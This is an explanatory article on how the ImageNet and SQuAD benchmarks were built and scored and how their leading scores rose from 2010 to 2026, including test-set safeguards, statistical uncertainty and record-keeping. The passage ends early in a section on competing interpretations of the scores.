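# ImageNet and SQuAD scores as measures of AI progress

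## What ImageNet and SQuAD ask, and how answers are scored

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a collection of questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Researchers use both as benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. On ImageNet, a system has to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 classes. On SQuAD, it has to answer a question by picking out a stretch of text from a paragraph. The ImageNet competition began in 2010 and SQuAD appeared in 2016, and on both the best scores passed the published figures for human performance within a few years. Many observers took these gains as evidence that AI in general was advancing fast. Whether they were right depends partly on who wrote the questions, what counts as a correct answer, and who could see the answer key.

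### How ImageNet's photographs got their labels

According to its website, ImageNet was started because computer vision lacked a common problem with an agreed measure of success, and because learning methods needed far more images than the collections of the time held. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synonym sets", or synsets. WordNet arranges its synsets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". Unlike a plain list of words, it also separates the bank of a river from the bank that lends money. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets, and the team wanted 500 to 1,000 images for each.

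To collect images, the team entered every synonym in each synset into several search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures per search, so the team also combined terms ("whippet" became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per synset on average. Most were wrong, since only about one in ten image search results at the time showed the right thing.

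Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filtered the candidate images. They saw a batch of candidates with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Under the instructions, a picture counted even if the object was partly hidden or stood among other things. Workers did not have to name what a picture showed. The label "whippet" therefore means that enough people, when asked about whippets, agreed that there was one somewhere in the photograph. A different label might fit as well or better, which becomes important once scores get close to 100%.

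The number of workers needed to verify an image depended on the synset. For each synset, at least ten workers voted on an initial sample of images, and Deng and colleagues used those votes to estimate how reliable any given tally was. If two workers said yes and none said no, the probability that the image showed a cat was 0.97. For "Burmese cat", the same two votes gave a probability of only 0.83, so the procedure collected more votes. A separate group then checked a sample of mammal and vehicle synsets from every level of the hierarchy and found 99.7% of the images correct.

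### The 1,000 classes of the competition

By August 2014 the full collection had grown to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). But an "ImageNet score" in a paper or news story is nearly always a score on a much smaller set that the organisers of the yearly competition (ILSVRC) drew from the collection.

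For the first competition, the organisers picked 1,000 synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. No class could contain another, so the list could not include both "dog" and "whippet". In 2011 they replaced 321 classes. They dropped "New Zealand beach", for instance, because a new task that year required systems to draw a box around the object, which cannot be done sensibly for a beach. In 2012 they replaced 90 more classes with dog breeds. The list has not changed since, and 120 of its classes are dog breeds. A good part of the test would be strange to someone with an ordinary knowledge of dogs, cars and furniture, and a fair amount of it measures the ability to tell similar animals apart.

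The training images come from ImageNet. For testing, the organisers collected new photographs with the same search-and-vote procedure and split them at random into a validation set of 50,000 and a test set of 100,000. Each class has 50 validation images and 100 test images, so common and rare objects count equally. Because the split was random, the two sets differ only by chance. The training images were collected the same way, so they look much like the images in both sets. This similarity makes the test easier for a system than most practical uses would be.

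The organisers repeated the accuracy check on this smaller set, examining 1,500 of the test images by hand. They found five wrong labels, which again put label accuracy at 99.7%. Later researchers tested the labels more strictly, with less reassuring results.

### Top-1 and top-5 error

If a photograph shows a strawberry and an apple but its recorded label is "strawberry", a system that answers "apple" has made no real mistake, yet simply comparing its answer with the label would mark it wrong. This problem was bound to come up often, because Russakovsky and colleagues could not afford to label every object in more than a million images. They therefore let each system give five labels per image and counted the image as correct if any of the five matched the recorded label.

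In symbols, let C_i be the recorded label of image i and let c_i1 to c_i5 be the system's five guesses. Let d_ij be 0 if guess j matches C_i and 1 if it does not. Over N test images the top-5 error is

error = (1/N) × Σ_i min_j d_ij

The minimum over j is 0 if any guess is right, so the formula gives the share of images on which all five guesses miss. Top-1 error counts only the system's highest-confidence guess. Top-1 accuracy is 100% minus top-1 error, and it can never be higher than the same system's top-5 accuracy.

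Top-5 scoring also gives a system full marks if it ranks "Italian greyhound" first and "whippet" second for a photograph of a single dog labelled "whippet". The list has 120 dog breeds, and five guesses let a system cover most of the plausible ones. Top-5 error is therefore a fair measure of whether a system has roughly the right idea, but a lenient measure of whether it knows the answer. Random guessing still rarely succeeds. With 1,000 equally common classes, five different random guesses include the right label 0.5% of the time, and a single guess is right 0.1% of the time.

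At first the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, under which confusing two breeds of dog counted as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the competing teams in the same order. From 2012 on the organisers used only top-5, because it was the simplest measure and the best suited to data with a single label per image. Top-1 and top-5 figures are still not interchangeable as descriptions of how good a system is, so comparing a top-5 figure from one year with a top-1 figure from another is misleading.

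### How crowd workers wrote SQuAD

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) cite ImageNet as a model for *SQuAD*. They wanted a reading dataset that was large enough to train modern systems and had questions written by people. Earlier reading tests with good questions were small (one well-regarded set had 2,640), and the large ones were partly artificial, made by blanking out words in news summaries.

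The SQuAD team ranked English Wikipedia articles by the links between them, took the top 10,000, and drew 536 of those at random. After discarding short paragraphs, they had 23,215 left. Crowd workers in the United States and Canada read each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted the answers in the text. The team recommended spending four minutes on each paragraph and paid nine dollars an hour. The workers wrote 107,785 questions in total.

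In one SQuAD passage, precipitation "falls under gravity". To answer the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" with "gravity", a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause. In the SQuAD team's manual check of 192 questions, 64% differed in sentence structure from the passage that answered them. A third required recognizing a synonym, about 14% required combining several sentences, and roughly 9% required outside knowledge.

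Every SQuAD answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the paragraph. This makes scoring easy but rules out yes-or-no questions, summaries, and anything the text implies without stating. The workers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them. To discourage them from echoing the text, the team disabled copying and pasting and reminded them at every paragraph to use their own words. Even so, the workers had just read the answers when they wrote the questions. Someone looking for information asks differently, and may well ask about something the paragraph does not cover.

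The team split the data by article, using 80% of the articles for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so no test question is about an article used in training. (The SQuAD papers call the validation set the "development set".) Additional workers marked their own answers to the validation and test questions, so each of these questions has at least three reference answers.

### Exact match and F1

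Those extra answers were needed because people who agree on the answer often disagree on where it begins and ends. In a typical example from Rajpurkar and colleagues, one reader marked "monsoon trough" and another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". SQuAD's two scores treat such cases differently, but both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match (EM) is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the reference answers. If the only reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", the answer "monsoon trough" scores 0.

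F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the words in the reference that also occur in the answer. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After the scoring program removes "the", the reference has four words: movement, of, monsoon, trough. The answer has two, and both occur in the reference, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/4. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. The program computes F1 against each reference answer, keeps the highest score, and averages over all questions. A system's EM can never exceed its F1, because an exact match scores 1 on both.

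F1 measures only word overlap, so an answer that reverses the meaning of the reference answer can still score well. A Stanford course handout includes a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, whom the police sent back to Gospić "for not having a residence permit". The question is why he had to return, and the reference answer is "not having a residence permit". A system that answered "having a residence permit" would get the reason backwards but score 0.86, well above the harmless "monsoon trough". Such cases are probably too rare to change an average over thousands of questions by much. They are still a reason to read F1 as a measure of whether a system found the right place in the text, and to look at EM as well.

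### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

Every question in SQuAD 1.1, the standard version of the original test, has an answer in the accompanying paragraph. A system can therefore choose the span that looks most closely related to the question without checking whether the text really supports it as an answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) described this guarantee as one cause of the gap between high SQuAD scores and real understanding, and they built SQuAD 2.0 to remove it.

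SQuAD 2.0 added 53,775 questions that crowd workers wrote about the same paragraphs, each impossible to answer from the text. Each question had to concern things the paragraph mentions, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales without naming the treaty, then lists the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The new question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The system should abstain, but one that only searches for the name of a law near the date will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

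When people or machines answered an unanswerable question, about half of their wrong answers were exactly the tempting one. The best system scored at least 15 F1 points higher on unanswerable questions that the team generated automatically, by swapping names and numbers or by pairing questions with the wrong paragraph, than on the handmade ones. Of 100 supposedly unanswerable handmade questions that the team inspected, seven had an answer.

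On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any answer scores 0, under both EM and F1. Of the 8,862 questions in the 2.0 test set, 4,332 have no answer, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9. On the original SQuAD, guessing a random phrase from the passage got an F1 of 4.3. One system design, trained and tested separately on each version, had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 and 66.3 on 2.0, and the second figure is less than 18 points above the score for always abstaining. A chart that plots scores from both versions as a single line is therefore misleading.

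| | Training | Validation | Test | Score without any skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC, 2012 onwards | 1,281,167 images | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.1% top-1 accuracy; 99.5% top-5 error |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 87,599 questions | 10,570 | 9,533 | about 1 EM, 4 F1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 130,319 questions | 11,873 | 8,862 | 48.9 EM and F1 |

### Who can see the answers

A test score means little if developers can tune their system against the answer key, which can happen without cheating. If a laboratory tries 200 equally good variants of a system, their scores on any one test set will differ a little by luck, and if it publishes the best score, that score will be slightly too high. The effect could in principle add up when a whole field spends years choosing methods by their scores on the same data. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and ImageNet and SQuAD have different safeguards against it.

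The ImageNet organisers released the test photographs but withheld the labels, though they later published those for 2010. To get a test score, a researcher runs the system on all 100,000 images and uploads a file of predictions to the organisers' server. The ImageNet site still offers this service for the test set used from 2012 to 2017, and researchers are asked to make no more than two submissions a week. The limit is meant to prevent overfitting, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software.

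In May 2015 the organisers announced on the ImageNet website that a group had evaded the limit of two submissions a week by opening extra accounts. In June they identified the group as a team from the Chinese company Baidu, which had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, including more than 40 times over five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions in the whole period.

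The episode shows how seriously the organisers took the test set, yet most papers report scores on the validation set, probably mainly for convenience. According to the ImageNet page for the 2017 competition, the organisers released a random 50,000 of 150,000 labelled photographs with their labels as validation data. Anyone who has downloaded them can score a system as often as they like, with no account and no weekly limit. Researchers can collect fresh images to check whether repeated use of the validation set has inflated the published scores.

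SQuAD's makers were stricter and withheld the whole test set, including the questions, "to preserve the integrity of test results". Stanford publishes the validation set and the scoring program. Because teams can't see the test questions, they submit their system instead of its predictions. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017) describe the process in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*. A team uploads its code to CodaLab, a platform for reproducible computing, and gets it to run there on the public validation set. The organisers then run it on the hidden test set and post the score on a public ranking.

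This took a good deal of work because every team's program had its own software requirements. But as the three authors pointed out at the time, having the programs also meant that anyone running the benchmark could later test the same systems on new questions. The protection is strong but incomplete, since a team can still learn a little about the hidden set from each posted score.

### How much of a score is luck

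Even an untouched test set is only a sample, and a different 100,000 photographs from the same source would have given a slightly different score. Russakovsky and colleagues measured this variation with a method called the bootstrap. They drew 100,000 images at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some came up more than once and others not at all. They computed the system's error on that draw and repeated this at least 20,000 times. The range that holds the middle 99.9% of the results is a 99.9% confidence interval.

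The intervals are narrow, extending less than half a percentage point either way for all the leading classification entries from 2012 to 2014. Google's winning entry in 2014 had a top-5 error of 6.66% (interval 6.40 to 6.92), and the runner-up, from Oxford, had 7.32% (7.05 to 7.60). These intervals don't overlap, so luck in the choice of images does not explain the order of the top two. The third and fourth entries that year, at 8.06% and 8.11%, were too close to separate.

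A textbook formula gives nearly the same interval widths. The standard error of a proportion p measured on N cases is the square root of p(1 − p)/N, and a 99.9% interval extends about 3.3 standard errors to each side. The interval is about 1.4 times as wide on the validation set, which has half as many images. This uncertainty is negligible compared with the gains of the competition years, which were often several points, but it matters when papers report improvements of a tenth of a point.

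SQuAD has far fewer test questions, so luck plays a larger part. For a system with an EM of about 91 on the 2.0 test set, the formula gives a margin of roughly one point either way. The top two entries in Stanford's ranking for that version have EM scores of 90.939 and 90.871, a difference of six questions out of 8,862. Comparing two systems on the same questions is somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. But the questions come from just 28 Wikipedia articles, and a system that copes badly with one article may miss many of its questions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives. All these intervals, including those for ImageNet, cover only the chance variation from drawing other cases from the same source by the same procedure.

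## How the scores rose, from 2010 to 2026

Over eight yearly competitions, the winning top-5 error on ImageNet fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. On the original SQuAD, the best F1 rose from 51 in 2016 to nearly 96 in 2021. These gains are too large to be luck in the choice of test cases, which moves a score by a point or so at most. But neither benchmark's scores are fully comparable over time. The ImageNet organisers changed the classes twice, researchers later switched to another metric, and more and more systems used outside data. A single trend line through all the scores would mix the effects of these changes with improvements in the systems.

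For ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues published the competition results up to 2014. Codesota's *Image Classification · ImageNet*, an online list of benchmark scores, has the figures for 2015 and 2017. Most of the later scores are in OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a list that volunteers maintain.

| Date | Leading system | Top-5 error, test set | Top-1 accuracy, validation set |
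|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) | 63.3% (with extra training data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | – |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | – |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | – |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | about 3.0% | – |
| 2017 | SENet (Momenta) | 2.25% | – |
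| November 2019 | Noisy Student (Google) | – | 88.4% |
| January 2021 | Meta Pseudo Labels (Google) | – | 90.2% |
| March 2022 | Model soups | – | 90.98% |
| May 2022 | CoCa (Google) | – | 91.0% |
| February 2023 | BASIC-L trained with Lion (Google) | – | 91.1% |
| November 2023 | OmniVec | – | 92.4% |

### The competition years

The winners of 2010 and 2011 relied on hand-designed features. Their programs described small patches of each photograph with summaries such as SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes within a patch. The programs then encoded these descriptions as one long list of numbers for the whole image. A support vector machine learned to tell the classes apart by drawing boundaries between groups of these lists. Only eleven teams entered the contest in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012.

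One of the six was a University of Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, whose system was later called AlexNet. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which starts from the raw colour values of the pixels. The first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a large value wherever the image contains a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, and so on, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Training sets the filters, so nobody has to design them. It adjusts all the numbers in the network (60 million in this case) a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the error on the training images.

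Convolutional networks existed before 2012. The Toronto team had an efficient program for running a large one on graphics processors (GPUs), and ImageNet provided more than a million labelled photographs to train it on. The team also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training so that no part depends too much on another.

AlexNet's error of 16.4% in 2012 was more than nine points below the 25.8% with which the Xerox team had won in 2011. The two years' tests differed slightly because the organisers had replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which probably made the 2012 test a little harder, if anything. The gap was about as large among the 2012 entries, which were tested on the same photographs. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used the older methods and had an error of 26.2%, and the Xerox team had 27.1%.

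In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the three previous years combined, and most of them entered convolutional networks. At least nine beat AlexNet's 2012 score. The winner, the company Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks. It had chosen their designs with the help of a technique for visualising what each layer responds to.

In 2014, 36 teams took part and the winning error almost halved. The main change was depth, the number of layers in a network. The Oxford team, which came second, tried networks with up to 19 layers. Google's GoogLeNet had layers that shrink the data between steps, so the network could be deeper and wider without much more computation.

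Simply stacking more layers soon stopped helping. Beyond a certain depth, plain networks did worse even on the images they were trained on, so overfitting was not the reason. Microsoft's ResNet, the winner of 2015, got around this with residual connections. If x is the input to a block of layers and F(x) is what the block computes, the block passes on

x + F(x)

so it only has to learn a correction to its input. A block with nothing useful to add can keep F(x) close to zero and let x through unchanged. The correction signals of training also reach the early layers more easily, because the sum gives them a direct path back. Microsoft could train networks of 152 layers this way.

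The last two contests brought smaller gains. In 2016 a team from a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security won by combining several existing designs. In 2017 the driving-software company Momenta won with SENet, which adds a small component that strengthens or weakens each filter's output depending on the image.

Top-5 error first dropped below the published human figure of 5.1% in February 2015, when a Microsoft Research team reported 4.94%. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, credits residual networks with this result, but it links to the February paper, which used an earlier design. Residual networks (ResNet) came at the end of that year.

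### ImageNet since 2017

After the competition ended, researchers kept using the data but changed how they reported results. Papers with Code, a website that collected scores from published papers, became the new reference point. Byerly and colleagues reviewed its 40 highest ImageNet scores and called it the best-known record of leading methods. The site ranked methods by top-1 accuracy, and the scores are nearly always from the validation set.

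The switch to top-1 accuracy makes the room for improvement look much larger. By 2017, models had little left to gain in top-5 accuracy but could still improve in top-1. Meta Pseudo Labels has a top-1 accuracy of 90.2% and a top-5 accuracy of 98.8%, which leaves errors of 9.8% and 1.2%. Microsoft's Florence, another 2021 model, has a top-5 error just under 1%.

The starting point of the top-1 series depends on which version of AlexNet is used. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), the best system of 2022 scored 91.0%, 27.7 points higher than a decade before. That implies a start of 63.3%, the score of seven AlexNet-style networks averaged together, two of them trained on extra images. Other accounts give 56.5%, the score of a single network of slightly different design that comes with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A chart that ends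 with the best large model shows a rise of about 35 points if it starts at 56.5%, and about 28 if it starts at 63.3%.

Pretraining was the main source of gains after 2017. Developers first train a network on a very large collection of images from outside ImageNet, then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The network already has useful filters by then, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The AI Index mentions Instagram photographs as one such collection, and Google has a private one called JFT. In January 2021 the best score was 90.2% with extra data and 86.5% without. About a year later the gap had narrowed, with scores of 91.0% and 88.5%.

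Several of the record systems also found ways around the shortage of labels:

- For Noisy Student, Google trained one network on ImageNet, had it label a large collection of unlabelled photographs, and trained a second network on those labels while distorting the images to make the task harder.
- Meta Pseudo Labels added feedback, adjusting the first network according to how well the second one did.
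- CoCa learned from images paired with text. It has 2.1 billion adjustable numbers, 35 times as many as AlexNet.

Very different network designs could reach nearly the same ImageNet score. In October 2020 the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words, scored 88.55%. The best convolutional network at the time scored 88.61%.

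By 2022 the yearly gain was down to a tenth of a point. The model-soups result came from fine-tuning a model several times with different settings and averaging the weights of the resulting copies. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) reached 91.1% by changing only the training rule of an existing model, BASIC-L, which scored 90.9% with an older rule. They found the new rule, Lion, through an automated search that mutated and selected short programs until one worked better than the standard rules. On 50,000 images, a tenth of a point is 50 images, and the 99.9% interval around a score of 91% extends about 0.4 points each way, so the order of the top systems of 2022 and early 2023 is mostly a matter of chance.

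In November 2023, *OmniVec* reported 92.4%, the highest published score. Its model uses one central network for images, video, audio, depth maps, 3D scans and text, on the idea that training on one kind of data helps with the others. Before fine-tuning on ImageNet, it scored 88.6%. An ordinary vision model enlarged to a similar size scored 89.1%.

OmniVec's jump of 1.3 points is too large to be luck, but it calls for caution. It followed years of gains a tenth that size. OpenCodePapers does not list OmniVec's 92.4%, and it lists a successor, OmniVec2, at only 89.3%. The formal record is 92.4%, from November 2023, but the 91.1% from February 2023 is safer to quote because it is close to what several other strong systems had achieved. No later system seems to have passed either score.

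As accuracy rose, training also became cheaper and faster, which a chart of the best scores doesn't show. In October 2017 one team paid about $1,100 for the computing needed to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy, close to GoogLeNet's winning score of 2014. In 2020, according to the AI Index, training to that accuracy cost $7.43. In a separate speed contest, the shortest training time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, partly because the entrants used far more chips.

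### SQuAD 1.1

Stanford's public ranking dates every entry, so the SQuAD record is easier to follow than ImageNet's. All scores in the table are from the hidden test sets. The baseline scores are for version 1.0 of SQuAD, on which results were similar to those on version 1.1. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are combined into one answer.

| Date | System | Type | EM | F1 |
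|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD 1.1** | *Human figure* | | *82.3* | *91.2* |
| June 2016 | Stanford's baseline | single | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM (Singapore Management University) | single | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks (Salesforce) | ensemble | 71.6 | 80.4 |
| March 2017 | ReasoNet (Microsoft) | ensemble | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo (Allen Institute for AI) | ensemble | 81.0 | 87.4 |
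| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ (Microsoft) | ensemble | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| 26 September 2018 | nlnet (Microsoft) | ensemble | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT (Google) | ensemble | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| May 2019 | XLNet (Google and Carnegie Mellon) | single | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| July 2021 | ANNA (LG) | single | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| **SQuAD 2.0** | *Human figure* | | *86.8* | *89.5* |
| May 2018 | BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo, adapted by Stanford | single | 63.4 | 66.3 |
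| November 2018 | BERT (Google) | single | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA (Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK) | ensemble | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT (Google and Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) | ensemble | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| April 2020 | SA-Net on ALBERT (QIANXIN) | ensemble | 90.7 | 93.0 |
| June 2021 | IE-Net (Ricoh) | ensemble | 90.9 | 93.2 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues' baseline resembled the early ImageNet winners. A grammar program marked the phrases in each paragraph, and a statistical model (logistic regression) scored them as candidate answers using 180 million hand-specified features, such as how many words the question shares with the sentence around the phrase. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the validation set were phrases of this kind, so the design could not get far beyond 77% exact matches. Neural networks beat the baseline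 within about ten weeks. Rajpurkar and colleagues could already cite an F1 of 70.3 from two researchers in Singapore when their paper on the dataset went to print.

The early neural systems were built around attention between the question and the paragraph. The network turns each word into a list of numbers, a vector. Let p_i be the vector for word i of the paragraph and q_j the vector for word j of the question. The network computes a score s_ij for how closely the two are related, and turns the scores for each paragraph word into weights that add up to 1:

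a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

It then gives paragraph word i the weighted average Σ_j a_ij q_j, which summarizes the part of the question most relevant to that word. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", most of the weight for the paragraph word "falls" would be on "fall". Finally, the network estimates how likely each position in the paragraph is to be the start of the answer and how likely it is to be the end. The best pair of positions gives the answer, which can be any span, so the baseline's ceiling no longer applies.

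Teams refined this scheme through 2016 and 2017. Some systems read the text several times, and others let the words in a paragraph attend to each other as well as to the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues noted that more than 17 teams had submitted systems by April 2017.

Pretraining arrived in November 2017, and Stanford's SQuAD ranking contains a good test of its effect. In September, the Allen Institute for AI entered a single model called BiDAF + Self Attention, which scored an F1 of 81.0. Six weeks later it entered the same design with ELMo added. F1 rose to 85.8, and EM rose by more than six points. ELMo is a network that learns to predict words in a large body of ordinary text. The institute fed ELMo's internal vectors into the question-answering model as extra input and used no new SQuAD questions.

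On 3 January 2018, Microsoft's r-net+ reached an EM of 82.650, just above the human score of 82.304. Two days later, Alibaba entered a system that scored 82.440. Microsoft's margin over the human score was 33 questions out of 9,533, which chance could easily explain. Both systems were ensembles. The earliest single model to beat the human EM came from the Chinese tutoring company Yuanfudao and is dated May 2018.

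F1 scores took longer to pass the human figure. Microsoft's nlnet reached 91.202 in early September 2018, two hundredths of a point short, and a new version scored 91.677 on 26 September.

That lead lasted nine days, until Google's BERT scored 93.160 with a much simpler method. Its designers trained a large network, made mostly of attention layers, to predict hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. For SQuAD, they added one small layer to mark where the answer starts and ends, then fine-tuned the whole network on the dataset's questions. Most of the specialised components of the previous two years turned out to be unnecessary. Even a single BERT model scored above both human figures.

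XLNet, which used a different pretraining task, added almost two points of F1 in May 2019. The next two records each added about a third of a point.

### SQuAD 2.0

Stanford released SQuAD 2.0 in mid-2018, when the best systems were already above the human exact-match (EM) score on the first version. Scores were about 20 points lower on the new version, where the record started at an F1 of 66.3.

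Scores recovered quickly. Microsoft's nlnet had reached 77.1 by September without BERT. BERT scored 83.1 in November, and within weeks nearly every leading entry was an extension of it. Many had a "verifier", an extra component that checks whether the paragraph supports the proposed answer and abstains if it does not. On 20 March 2019 an ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech-technology company iFLYTEK passed both human scores, with an F1 of 89.474 against 89.452 for humans.

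The best F1 had risen by 23 points in the ten months up to that point, but it rose by less than four in the following 27 months. The leading entry is still IE-Net, from the electronics company Ricoh, dated 4 June 2021, with an EM of 90.939 and an F1 of 93.214. Between April 2020 and that date, the best EM improved by 0.2 points, or 19 questions, which is again too little to show which system is better.

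### Outside data, ensembles and moving targets

During the competition years, outside training data hardly affected the ImageNet record. AlexNet gained about one point from it and Clarifai half a point, and the usual curve leaves those versions out. In 2014 the organisers officially allowed outside data in a separate track. The best entry there had an error of 11.4%, compared with 6.7% for GoogLeNet, which used the standard data. After 2017, the best scores all depended on outside images.

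SQuAD's ranking never separated systems that had learned from other text from those that hadn't, so from ELMo on, its scores partly measure how much other text a system has learned from. The ImageNet scores from 2010 to 2017 are a cleaner measure of better methods, because the training data stayed nearly the same. They are cleanest from 2012 to 2017, when the classes also stayed fixed and the error fell by a factor of seven.

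The gain from combining several networks in an ensemble is harder to subtract from the scores. AlexNet's 16.4% error came from five networks together, and one alone had an error of about 18% on the validation set. Microsoft combined six networks to get ResNet's 3.57%, though Codesota lists the score under the name of one of them. The best single ResNet had an error of about 4.5%.

Google entered BERT on SQuAD as both an ensemble and a single model on the same day, and the ensemble's EM was 87.4, compared with 85.1 for the single model. For ALBERT on SQuAD 2.0 the difference was 1.6 points, more than the whole field gained on that test from late 2019 to 2021. The 14 highest entries for SQuAD 2.0 are all ensembles, while the eight highest for SQuAD 1.1 are all single models. An ensemble's score is a real achievement, but running several networks takes several times as much computation, and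 part of a year-on-year gain may only reflect a team's willingness to use it.

The human score used for comparison also changed. The 2016 paper gave a human F1 of 86.8 for version 1.0 of SQuAD, and Stanford's ranking gives 91.2 for version 1.1. Entries for version 1.1 passed the first figure in November 2017 and the second in September 2018. Either figure may not describe human reading well, but a ten-month difference is large on a curve that covers only a few years.

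### The two curves compared

ImageNet scores took nearly five years from the first contest to reach the published human figure. SQuAD 1.1 scores took about 18 months on exact match (EM), and SQuAD 2.0 scores took ten months. Together, these times look like strong evidence that progress was speeding up.

Much of the difference disappears when both benchmarks are timed from a comparable point. The first two ImageNet contests took place before anyone had entered a large neural network. AlexNet won in autumn 2012, and Microsoft reached 4.94% error about 28 months later, in February 2015. SQuAD had neural entries almost from the start, and systems passed the human F1 27 months after its release. The amounts of progress are also similar. ImageNet error fell by a factor of 5.7 between the first contest and Microsoft's result, and the gap between SQuAD's F1 and 100 shrank by a factor of 5.9. The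 metrics differ, so this match is partly a coincidence, but it does count against the idea that machines caught up with humans much faster at reading than at object recognition.

By the AI Index's count, F1 scores took 25 months to pass the human score on the first version of SQuAD, starting from an entry of August 2016, and ten months on the second. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because teams working on SQuAD 2.0 began with two years of experience on the same paragraphs, and BERT appeared less than five months after SQuAD 2.0 was released.

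Each curve rises steeply at first, with one or two jumps when a new method arrives from outside the contest's usual approaches, and then stays nearly flat for a long time while teams compete over tenths of a point. The flat part began around 2021 on ImageNet and in the spring of 2020 on SQuAD 2.0.

### Who kept the records

The quality of the record depends on who kept it. Stanford and the organisers of the ImageNet competition scored every entry themselves on hidden test data. Papers with Code took its scores from papers, whose authors had measured them on public data. The AI Index drew its ImageNet charts largely from Papers with Code and its SQuAD chart from Stanford's ranking, so its charts do not independently confirm either source.

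Most of this record-keeping has since stopped. The newest entries in Stanford's SQuAD 2.0 ranking date from September 2023, and the best of them has an EM of 84.1, below both the human score and the scores teams had reached in early 2019. The ranking's code last changed in October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The 2021 AI Index charted SQuAD scores, but the technical chapter of the 2023 edition did not. That chapter still charted ImageNet scores, and described the past year's gain as very marginal. Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025.

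The remaining lists are incomplete, and their dates are inconsistent. The AI Index's figures imply a top-1 record of about 90.9% at the end of 2021, but OpenCodePapers has no entry dated 2021 above 90.2%. OpenCodePapers dates Meta Pseudo Labels, which scored 90.2%, to March 2020, probably because the first version of the paper appeared then. The AI Index dates that score to January 2021. In early 2026, OpenCodePapers still ranked CoCa first with 91.0%, although Chen and colleagues had published 91.1% three years earlier. Codesota's *ImageNet-1K* also ranks CoCa first. It dates the result to 2026, the year Codesota copied the score into its table, but the model is from May 2022.

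## Three views of what the rising scores show

Few researchers dispute the scores themselves. They disagree about what the rise in scores shows, and their positions are close to one of three views. The broad-progress view is that machines are getting better at seeing and reading in general. The narrow-skill view is that they are getting better only at two particular datasets. The ranking view is that a higher score indicates a better method, but the number itself means little outside the test.

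### The case for broad progress

The AI Index has for years used both benchmarks as indicators of progress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* presented the ImageNet curve as "a proxy for broader progress in supervised learning for image recognition" (supervised learning is learning from examples that people have labelled). The report offered SQuAD scores as one way to see recent progress in language processing.

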